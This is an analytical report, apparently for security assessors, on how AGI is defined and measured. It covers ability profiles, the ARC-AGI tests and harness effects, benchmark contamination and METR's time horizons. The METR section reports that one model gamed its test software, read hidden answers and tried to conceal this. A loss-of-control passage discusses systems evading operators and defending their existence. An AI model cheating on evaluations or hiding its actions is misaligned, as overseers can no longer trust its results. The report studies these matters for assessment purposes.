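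DeepMind's protocol has three stages. First, evaluators give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no developer can train on them, and an independent body should check the tasks and the results. Then a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to represent adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, the evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system beats in each faculty.

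The result is ten percentages with no total. A system below the human median on one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match nearly anyone in the sample. These thresholds are lower than they sound because the comparison group is adults with a secondary education. Beating half of them at medicine is far easier than beating half of all doctors, so a system could pass DeepMind's median and still fall short of "Competent" on the 2023 scale.

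The paper contains no results for real systems. Its three profiles are hypothetical because many of the necessary tests do not exist. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build some, focused on five abilities with few good tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed on 16 April and results were due on 1 June, according to the Japanese trade article *AGIはどうすれば実現するのか？* (@IT, 2026). In November DeepMind launched a narrower test, Humanity's First Exam, which uses 544 prompts to check how reliable language models are (Kelly, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, 2026). A government could adopt DeepMind's protocol now, but it would have to pay for the human sample and write many of the tasks.

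The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators for governments in June 2025. They rate AI on nine five-level scales, with the top level representing human-equivalent ability. The scales include handling objects and robotic intelligence, so they cover some of the physical abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues left out. Five levels are easier for a non-specialist to read than a table of percentages, but they are so coarse that a system could improve for a long time before its rating changed.

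### Do human tests suit machines?

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how abilities vary among people. GPT-5, which got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, does not follow the human pattern. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might not measure in a computer what they measure in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the theory also has critics within psychology.

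Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid the problem by testing many narrow abilities directly, without assuming that success at one implies success at the next. Burnell and colleagues instead use human psychology only as a starting point. They judge what a system achieves, not how, and expect later versions to include abilities that people lack, such as seeing with lidar. Neither reply establishes whether a low score on, say, attention predicts failure at real work, and Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to show this. Until they do, a profile is better evidence of where a machine differs from people than of what it will get wrong in use.

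A harder problem is deciding what counts as the machine. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not reveal how the parts fit together and because people use the whole system. They accept the awkward consequence that a model becomes "more intelligent" when someone gives it better software, much as a person would with a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat some of the same tools as hiding a weakness in the model. For a security assessment, testing the whole system is usually right, since an adversary will use whatever tools help. But an analyst should also record the score without tools, because a model that relies on an outside file for memory can lose that memory if an operator deletes the file.

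### Are the weights arbitrary?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings of the score could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, credits the score for resting on a theory that its proponents cannot rewrite to suit themselves. It also finds that the weights, the averaging rule and the way examiners adapt human tests are matters of choice.

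Reweighting the ten abilities does not change GPT-5's total much. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, the total would fall from 57% to about 51%. If speed were left out, as it is in DeepMind's list, the total would rise to 60%. Fourati's penalty lowers the total by more than 30 points, so the averaging rule deserves more debate than it gets.

Which abilities are on the list matters more than small changes in their weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory of human abilities but gives half of its generality score to sensorimotor skill, on the grounds that the body is central to human thought. Under that formula, a system without a body could score at most 50%, even if it were perfect at everything else. The weights within each ability can also be a poor fit for a particular user. *A Definition of AGI* gives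 4 points each to transcribing speech and to not making things up, which an intelligence agency would surely not treat as equally important. GPT-5 earned all 4 points for transcription and none for the other.

### Economic definitions

Other definitions are based on the work a machine can do rather than on its mental abilities. The best-known example is in OpenAI's charter. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work, across a wide range of domains, at or above human level. They found that the choice of definition accounts for some, but not all, of the disagreement among forecasters.

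The same machine can rate very differently under the two kinds of definition. A model with no lasting memory might handle most customer enquiries, routine programming and translation, because each job is short and arrives with its own instructions. It could come close to meeting an economic definition but score zero on one of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. Their score measures what a well-educated adult can typically do, not the specialist knowledge of a surgeon or tax lawyer, so a machine could also reach 100% and be unable to do many skilled jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not predict automation.

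Economic value is a poor measure of an AI system's generality, though it is attractive because governments already collect statistics on it. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

Timing is a more serious problem for warning. If a definition requires that machines replace workers, a government using it will get its warning only after companies have bought the system, regulators have allowed it and managers have reorganised around it. Morris and colleagues therefore count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, as does the RAND definition. Under both, a model that exists only inside a laboratory can already be general AI, and that is when early notice is most useful to a government.

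### Choosing a definition for a security question

For two of the five problems that Mitre put to the Senate, the sudden "wonder weapon" and the "malicious mentor", assessors need to watch for specific dangerous skills rather than general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues define several kinds of strategically important AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "cyberwarfare AI", which could plan and carry out sophisticated campaigns against power grids or defence networks, and "pandemic AI", which could engineer new pathogens. Assessors need test results for each of these skills, because an average over ten abilities could stay flat while a dangerous skill improved sharply.

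An economic definition fits the slower shift in national power better, and the oldest definition of AGI may fit best. Mark Gubrud coined the term in a 1997 article on military technologies to describe systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Under this definition, a defence ministry would look at supply, planning and maintenance as well as weapons. The ministry would still need figures on adoption. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) notes that generality alone does not transform a society. A technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to other inventions.

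The ability profiles are most useful for assessing loss of control. To evade its operators for weeks, a system would have to remember what it had done, plan ahead and learn from mistakes, and a profile shows those abilities separately. An analyst could choose memory storage, where GPT-5 scores zero, as an indicator in advance. A rise to 5 would add only 5 points to the total but would remove one reason to think that such a system could not keep operating alone. The paper separately defines two categories that describe the danger more directly: "self-sustaining AI", which can gather resources and defend its own existence, and "recursive AI", which can do all AI research without people.

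If a rival state announced that it had built AGI, the first task would be to find out what the state meant by the term. "Levels of AGI" is adequate for this because anyone using its definitions has to specify how well the system performs and on how many tasks. Both governments would then at least be discussing the same capabilities, which might make either one less likely to act on a misunderstanding.

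The designers of a combat aircraft for 2038 need a narrower measure, one that shows whether software will perceive, decide and react as well and as fast as a pilot when the radio link fails. They would learn little from a high total on Hendrycks and colleagues' score, because nine-tenths of it is unrelated to speed and none of it involves flying. They would do better to use DeepMind's method, by giving the same simulated missions to the software and to a sample of qualified pilots and recording reaction times as well as results.

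## ARC-AGI, a test built to measure generality

An ability profile records what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that skill is a poor sign of intelligence because a developer can produce it with enough training data or hand-written rules. A program built this way can master one task and still be unable to learn another. AlphaGo's victories, for example, could not be used to predict how well it would do at a game it had never played.

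Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, quotes his explanation that intelligence is a process and skill is its output. His formal definition uses four quantities: the scope of tasks considered, how far each task departs from what the system has met before (generalisation difficulty), the knowledge built into the system at the start (priors), and the practice it gets (experience). In simplified form, for systems that reach the same level of skill:

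intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game. If one needed a hundred practice games and the other a million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

Nobody outside the company that built a commercial model can calculate this ratio for it, because outsiders do not know what went into its training. Chollet therefore designed a test that keeps the denominator roughly equal for everyone. The puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, require only the basic understanding of objects and shapes that people acquire as small children. Every solver sees the same few examples for each puzzle, and each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising other puzzles should not help much.

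According to the commentary, efficient learning is probably not everything people mean by intelligence, but it is hard to deny that it is one sign of it. A security assessment needs only the second, weaker claim, because a system that learns unfamiliar tasks quickly could cope with an enemy network that nobody had prepared it for.

### One puzzle, step by step

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

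In one of the public puzzles, the first grid of each pair is three cells by three, with some cells coloured and the rest black. The second is nine by nine. A person might solve it like this:

1. The second grid is three times as wide and three times as tall, so it divides into nine blocks, each the size of the first grid.
2. Some blocks are completely black. Every other block is an exact copy of the first grid.
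3. The copies are in the positions where the first grid has a coloured cell, and the black blocks are where it has a black one. The rule is therefore to replace each coloured cell with a small copy of the whole picture.
4. The rule also works for the other pairs.
5. The solver applies it to the new grid and fills in all 81 cells. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

People take about 30 seconds to solve an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, but AI took years to do well. The winner of a 2020 competition with 913 teams solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by having a computer try huge numbers of possible rules. By 2024 the best entry had reached 53.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, says the breakthrough for commercial models came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. The foundation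 claims that no other benchmark of the time identified the change so precisely. It has an interest in promoting its own test, but larger models without this kind of reasoning had made little progress on the puzzles, so the jump did mark something new.

### Harder puzzles, then unfamiliar games

ARC Prize (2025) introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test kept the grids but made the rules harder, so a solver might have to apply several in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People take about 300 seconds on the average puzzle. More than 400 untrained people helped calibrate the test, and each puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts.

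OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. By the end of the year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize. The best entry in that year's public competition scored 24% on a separate private set at $0.20 a puzzle. In July 2026, about 14 months after o3's result, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5%.

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, uses simple video games. At each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and makes one move, by pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go".

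Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans score 100% therefore means that some people can solve each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored only 48% on the 25 public games.

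The score depends on how many moves the player needs:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of moves among people who completed that level. An AI that takes twice as many moves gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. The foundation caps the reward for beating people so one lucky shortcut cannot distort the total. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. Testers stop the AI when it has used five times the human number of moves. A model that cleared only the first level of every game, and did so just within that limit, would score about 0.27%.

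### The record on ARC-AGI-3

The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models. It has to send these games to the companies' servers, so there is a small risk of leaks. It keeps another 55 fully private for its competition.

| Date (2026) | Model | Games | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
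| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The first figure comes from the April edition of the foundation's paper. ARC Prize (2026) gave a launch-day score of 0.26% for frontier AI, but both figures are close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similarly low scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

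The Decoder reported that Sol beat Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%, using Sol's score on the public games, which the foundation considers easier and excludes from its official rankings. With the official setup, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the choice of games alone raised its score by about 70%.

### Why one model has two scores

Astra got both of its September scores on the same 55 games. The difference was the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test.

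OpenAI had explained the problem in July, after investigating Sol's poor results. Its models reason privately before each move. The official harness deleted that reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the start. Sol's score on the public games almost tripled, and it produced a sixth as much text.

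By September the foundation was testing models with two harnesses, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer built. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points above its best score on the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Evidently Astra could learn the games, and on the Standard harness it mainly lacked a good way to remember what it had learned.

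Some harnesses do a large part of the work themselves. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game that the researchers had not seen, but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation reasonably concluded that a score from a harness built for particular games is weak evidence of performance on other tasks. The Provider Adapter differs because its features are general. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a complaint that Astra's records rely on "heavy prompt optimization", but keeping a model's own reasoning between moves hardly counts as that, since people taking the test also remember their reasoning between moves.

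### What an analyst should report

An analyst should give both scores, with the conditions for each. For Astra, the entry might read: "On the semi-private games in September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter at high effort, at a cost of $18,817."

The Standard score is the right one for comparing companies or tracking a trend. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That comparison makes Astra's score look nearly 13 times Sol's, but it is eight times Sol's when both are tested on the same harness. The Provider Adapter score better indicates what an adversary could do with the model. Chollet told The Decoder that letting companies use different settings could make comparisons unfair, but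 he accepts it if the settings and cost are clearly reported.

The entry should include cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Astra's score of 99.9% cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, but that baseline counts moves and doesn't limit how much computing a model does between them. The price might not matter to an intelligence agency with a large budget, but it would matter to an army that wanted the same ability in thousands of vehicles.

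### Is ARC-AGI-3 saturated?

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. At Astra's launch, OpenAI claimed that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. This is true with the Provider Adapter, but there are still 37 points to gain on the Standard harness. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness too.

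ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change" but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its reasons are that the games are small and follow fixed rules, and that each has a definite end, unlike most real-world problems.

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it built ARC-AGI-3 to measure the gap between AI and that standard. Astra closed the gap on 55 unfamiliar games. Either Astra is close to AGI or the games cover only a small part of what the definition includes. The second is more likely, since solving 55 puzzle games quickly wouldn't show that a person could learn surgery. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* had made a similar objection in June, that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may only measure aptitude for those puzzles.

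The result is still notable. The foundation had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could finish, but Astra used about half as many as the human baseline.

### How benchmarks wear out

Saturation is hard to interpret because high scores can come from contamination as well as ability. Contamination happens when test questions or close copies of them get into a model's training data. The foundation found signs of this on its older puzzles, which store colours as numbers. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 correctly wrote that 3 meant green, although the instructions did not include the colour code. It had presumably learned the code from ARC data during training.

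Developers can also train for a test without seeing its hidden questions. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI said it had trained an early version of o3 on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. A company could go further and use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the results. The model would then have trained extensively on the same type of puzzle as the hidden ones, which defeats the purpose of Chollet's test even if the hidden puzzles themselves are new. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not.

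This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. A famous test of generality is especially vulnerable to this because a company that does well on it can say its model is general.

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 with this in mind. The earlier tests had about ten public puzzles for each private one, but ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for each public one, and the private games deliberately differ from the public ones. A company could still train on thousands of invented games. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra does not discuss what OpenAI trained it on, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the rise since March comes from better general learning and how much from practice at this kind of game. Giving Astra an unfamiliar task in a very different format would be a good check.

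Some tests also contain mistakes. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and OpenAI reported 98% for Astra in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers and corrected the benchmark. Scores from before and after the correction are therefore not strictly comparable.

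SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, had some flaws that lowered models' scores and others that raised them, and the effects may not have cancelled out. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which inflated their scores.

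### What a government learns from a saturated test

A high score that holds up on hidden tasks establishes a minimum level of ability. Astra's score shows that it can learn by trial and error, at least in small, orderly worlds. After September 2026, an official can therefore no longer argue that AI poses little danger in unfamiliar situations because it cannot learn this way. The score does not establish the upper limit of Astra's ability or show whether it could learn by trial and error in a power station's control system.

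The speed of the change matters more for warning. When the test came out, Semafor described it as a possible "canary in the coalmine" for general AI and reported Chollet's view that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress. The Standard score then rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months. A government that reviewed AI every March would have recorded almost complete failure in 2026, and by its next review the test would have been of little further use.

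The early low scores were also less reassuring than they seemed. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Scores can therefore stay near zero until models begin to understand the games, then rise quickly. The harness may also have lowered each score, as OpenAI found with Sol.

An agency that wants early warning needs the next test ready before the current one saturates. Sarma and colleagues at RAND found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months, while ARC-AGI-3 reached 99.9% on one of its two harnesses in just over five months. RAND recommends tests with new questions every month, tests that a computer generates as the model takes them, and secret question sets under strict access control. These cost more than a single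 published test because someone has to keep writing tasks and paying people to try them.

Later models are hard to rank without new tests. In the December 2026 newsletter *AI #197*, thezvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and judged it intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness. ARC-AGI-3 can't measure much improvement over the first Astra, which scored within a tenth of a percentage point of the maximum with the Provider Adapter, and the test was never designed to measure usefulness.

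ARC Prize is considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and produce open-ended innovations. Setting a human baseline for either will be difficult, because ten members of the public can show in an afternoon that a puzzle game is solvable, but not that an original discovery is achievable.

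## METR's time horizon and other measures of the trend

Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 become outdated too quickly to show how fast AI improves over several years. Researchers need a unit that works for both a weak model in 2019 and a strong one in 2026. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The model usually finishes much sooner than a person would, so a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can run unattended.

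### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR arrives at a horizon in five steps:

1. It assembles tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original suite had 170. One takes a person about three seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?), another 56 minutes (write a program that converts data from one format to another), and the longest about 30 hours.
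2. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where nobody tried or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length.
3. The model attempts each task several times, usually eight in the original study, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.
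4. METR fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. METR chooses the other two numbers, h and β, to fit the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two changes the exponent by as much as going from one hour to two.

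Once METR has both numbers, it can calculate the horizon for any success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the general rule, which for 80% success becomes:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

On the original suite, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The ratio between them, 10.7, implies a slope (β) of about 0.58. At that slope, Opus 4.5 would complete about 30% of 20-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds or less. METR does not publish 99% horizons. It estimated that measuring them would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty (METR, 2026).

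The same two numbers determine the whole curve, including the 80% figure, so that figure is not a separate measurement. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the curve flattens and the model's 80% horizon can fall. An official who saw only that figure might think the model had got worse.

### The record since GPT-4

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and tested many of the models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these values, among others:

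| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

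The intervals are too wide to rank neighbouring models with confidence. They matter much less for the long-run trend, since the horizon grew about 90-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

The table predates 3 March 2026, when METR removed a term from its fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too flat. This had overstated the horizons of the strongest models, which pass most of the tasks in the suite, because a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Removing the term cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

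After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the figure fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR considers the results legitimate.

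In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. That is a lower bound, so it cannot show how much better Mythos Preview was than Opus 4.6.

### Why the measurements stop at 16 hours

When METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR has human completion times for only five of those 31. The other 26 lengths are estimates, and METR found that about one estimate in five is wrong by a factor of more than four.

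With so few long tasks, the results on easy ones have too much influence on where the curve crosses 50%. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the curve became steeper.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, caused a different problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, it took advantage of flaws in the test software, dug out answers it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done. Its horizon depends on what one does with those attempts. METR (2026) calculated it in three ways:

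| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three values robust. An analyst could reasonably record no horizon for Sol and report the cheating instead, because a model that breaks into its own test has shown a skill relevant to cyberattack.

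METR has since published harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities AI research depends on are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work requires judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

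### How fast is the horizon doubling?

METR has published several doubling times, which differ mainly in the period they cover. The last column of the table converts each into growth per year.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (original paper) | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

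The doubling time that some people give as "about four months" is close to the 131-day figure. The UK AI Security Institute applies a similar measure to cyber tasks and also reports doubling within months.

The doubling time should be more reliable than any single horizon. If METR's human testers all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, supports this. Varying the assumptions about human times never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

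An error that grows with the length of the task would change the estimated doubling time. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times, so if the estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. When METR enlarged the suite in January, the estimate for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

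The same proportional increase in time horizon may also be harder for AI at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Models passed through the easier range in 2024, so the 89-day figure may overstate the underlying rate of progress.

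Forecasters disagree about which rate will last. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. However, TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Outsiders cannot fully check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

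The 89-day figure is the weakest basis for a government forecast because it covers the shortest period and METR's table gives no confidence interval for it. The 196-day figure covers the longest period but gives a lot of weight to models from before 2023. A planner should probably calculate with both and treat four months as the middle case.

### Objections to the method

The most obvious objection is that nearly all the tasks involve software. METR replies that progress in other fields also looks exponential. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. Self-driving was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling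 about every 20 months.

This answers part of the objection. The software trend is real, and it is directly relevant to cyberattack. But an analyst cannot assume that a time horizon measured on software tasks applies to other work. METR estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Another complaint is that the tasks are too clean. Each has complete instructions and a score that a computer can calculate, while much real work has neither. Companies can also use automatically scored tasks for training, so models may be unusually good at the kind of work METR measures. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the model works. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. METR also acknowledges on its tracker that performance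 drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program scoring it.

Some critics say METR has too little data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the sample of human testers exceedingly small and biased. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, the suite had only 14 tasks of that length, and their topics were public. A company could have raised its score by training on similar tasks, even by accident. METR accepts that individual horizons are imprecise but defends the long-run slope, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000 and random errors in human times hardly affect the slope.

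The 50% success threshold also seems low. METR replies that higher success rates are harder to measure and that the 80% trend is very similar. In the original paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. Whether 50% is too low depends on the use. Software that flies an aircraft or relays orders needs to succeed nearly every time, so even 80% is too low. A lower rate may be enough for hacking, because an attacker can fail repeatedly with little consequence.

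A hacker using a model with a 50% success rate would have an 87.5% chance of succeeding within three attempts only if the attempts were independent. But METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore get it through about two-thirds of the tasks at most.

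In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's chart with figures from inside AI companies. On the chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He calculates that horizons predicted from benchmark scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

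Part of this gap probably comes from who was timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. METR's horizons reflect how long tasks take someone new to a project, but a company's researchers already know their projects. If the same ratio applied at OpenAI, it would reduce the gap from 33-fold to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would predict, which is more troubling for METR's trend. Four months is a short record, but a government that can obtain such figures should give them more weight than benchmark results when assessing what AI is doing in practice.

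### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, the institute behind FrontierMath, measures the trend without human times. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. Epoch gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then finds the values that best fit all the available results together:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

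The curve has the same shape as METR's, but Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it. Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. If models A and B share one benchmark and B and C share another, Epoch can compare A with C. Epoch can also add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate, so the index can remain useful longer than any single test.

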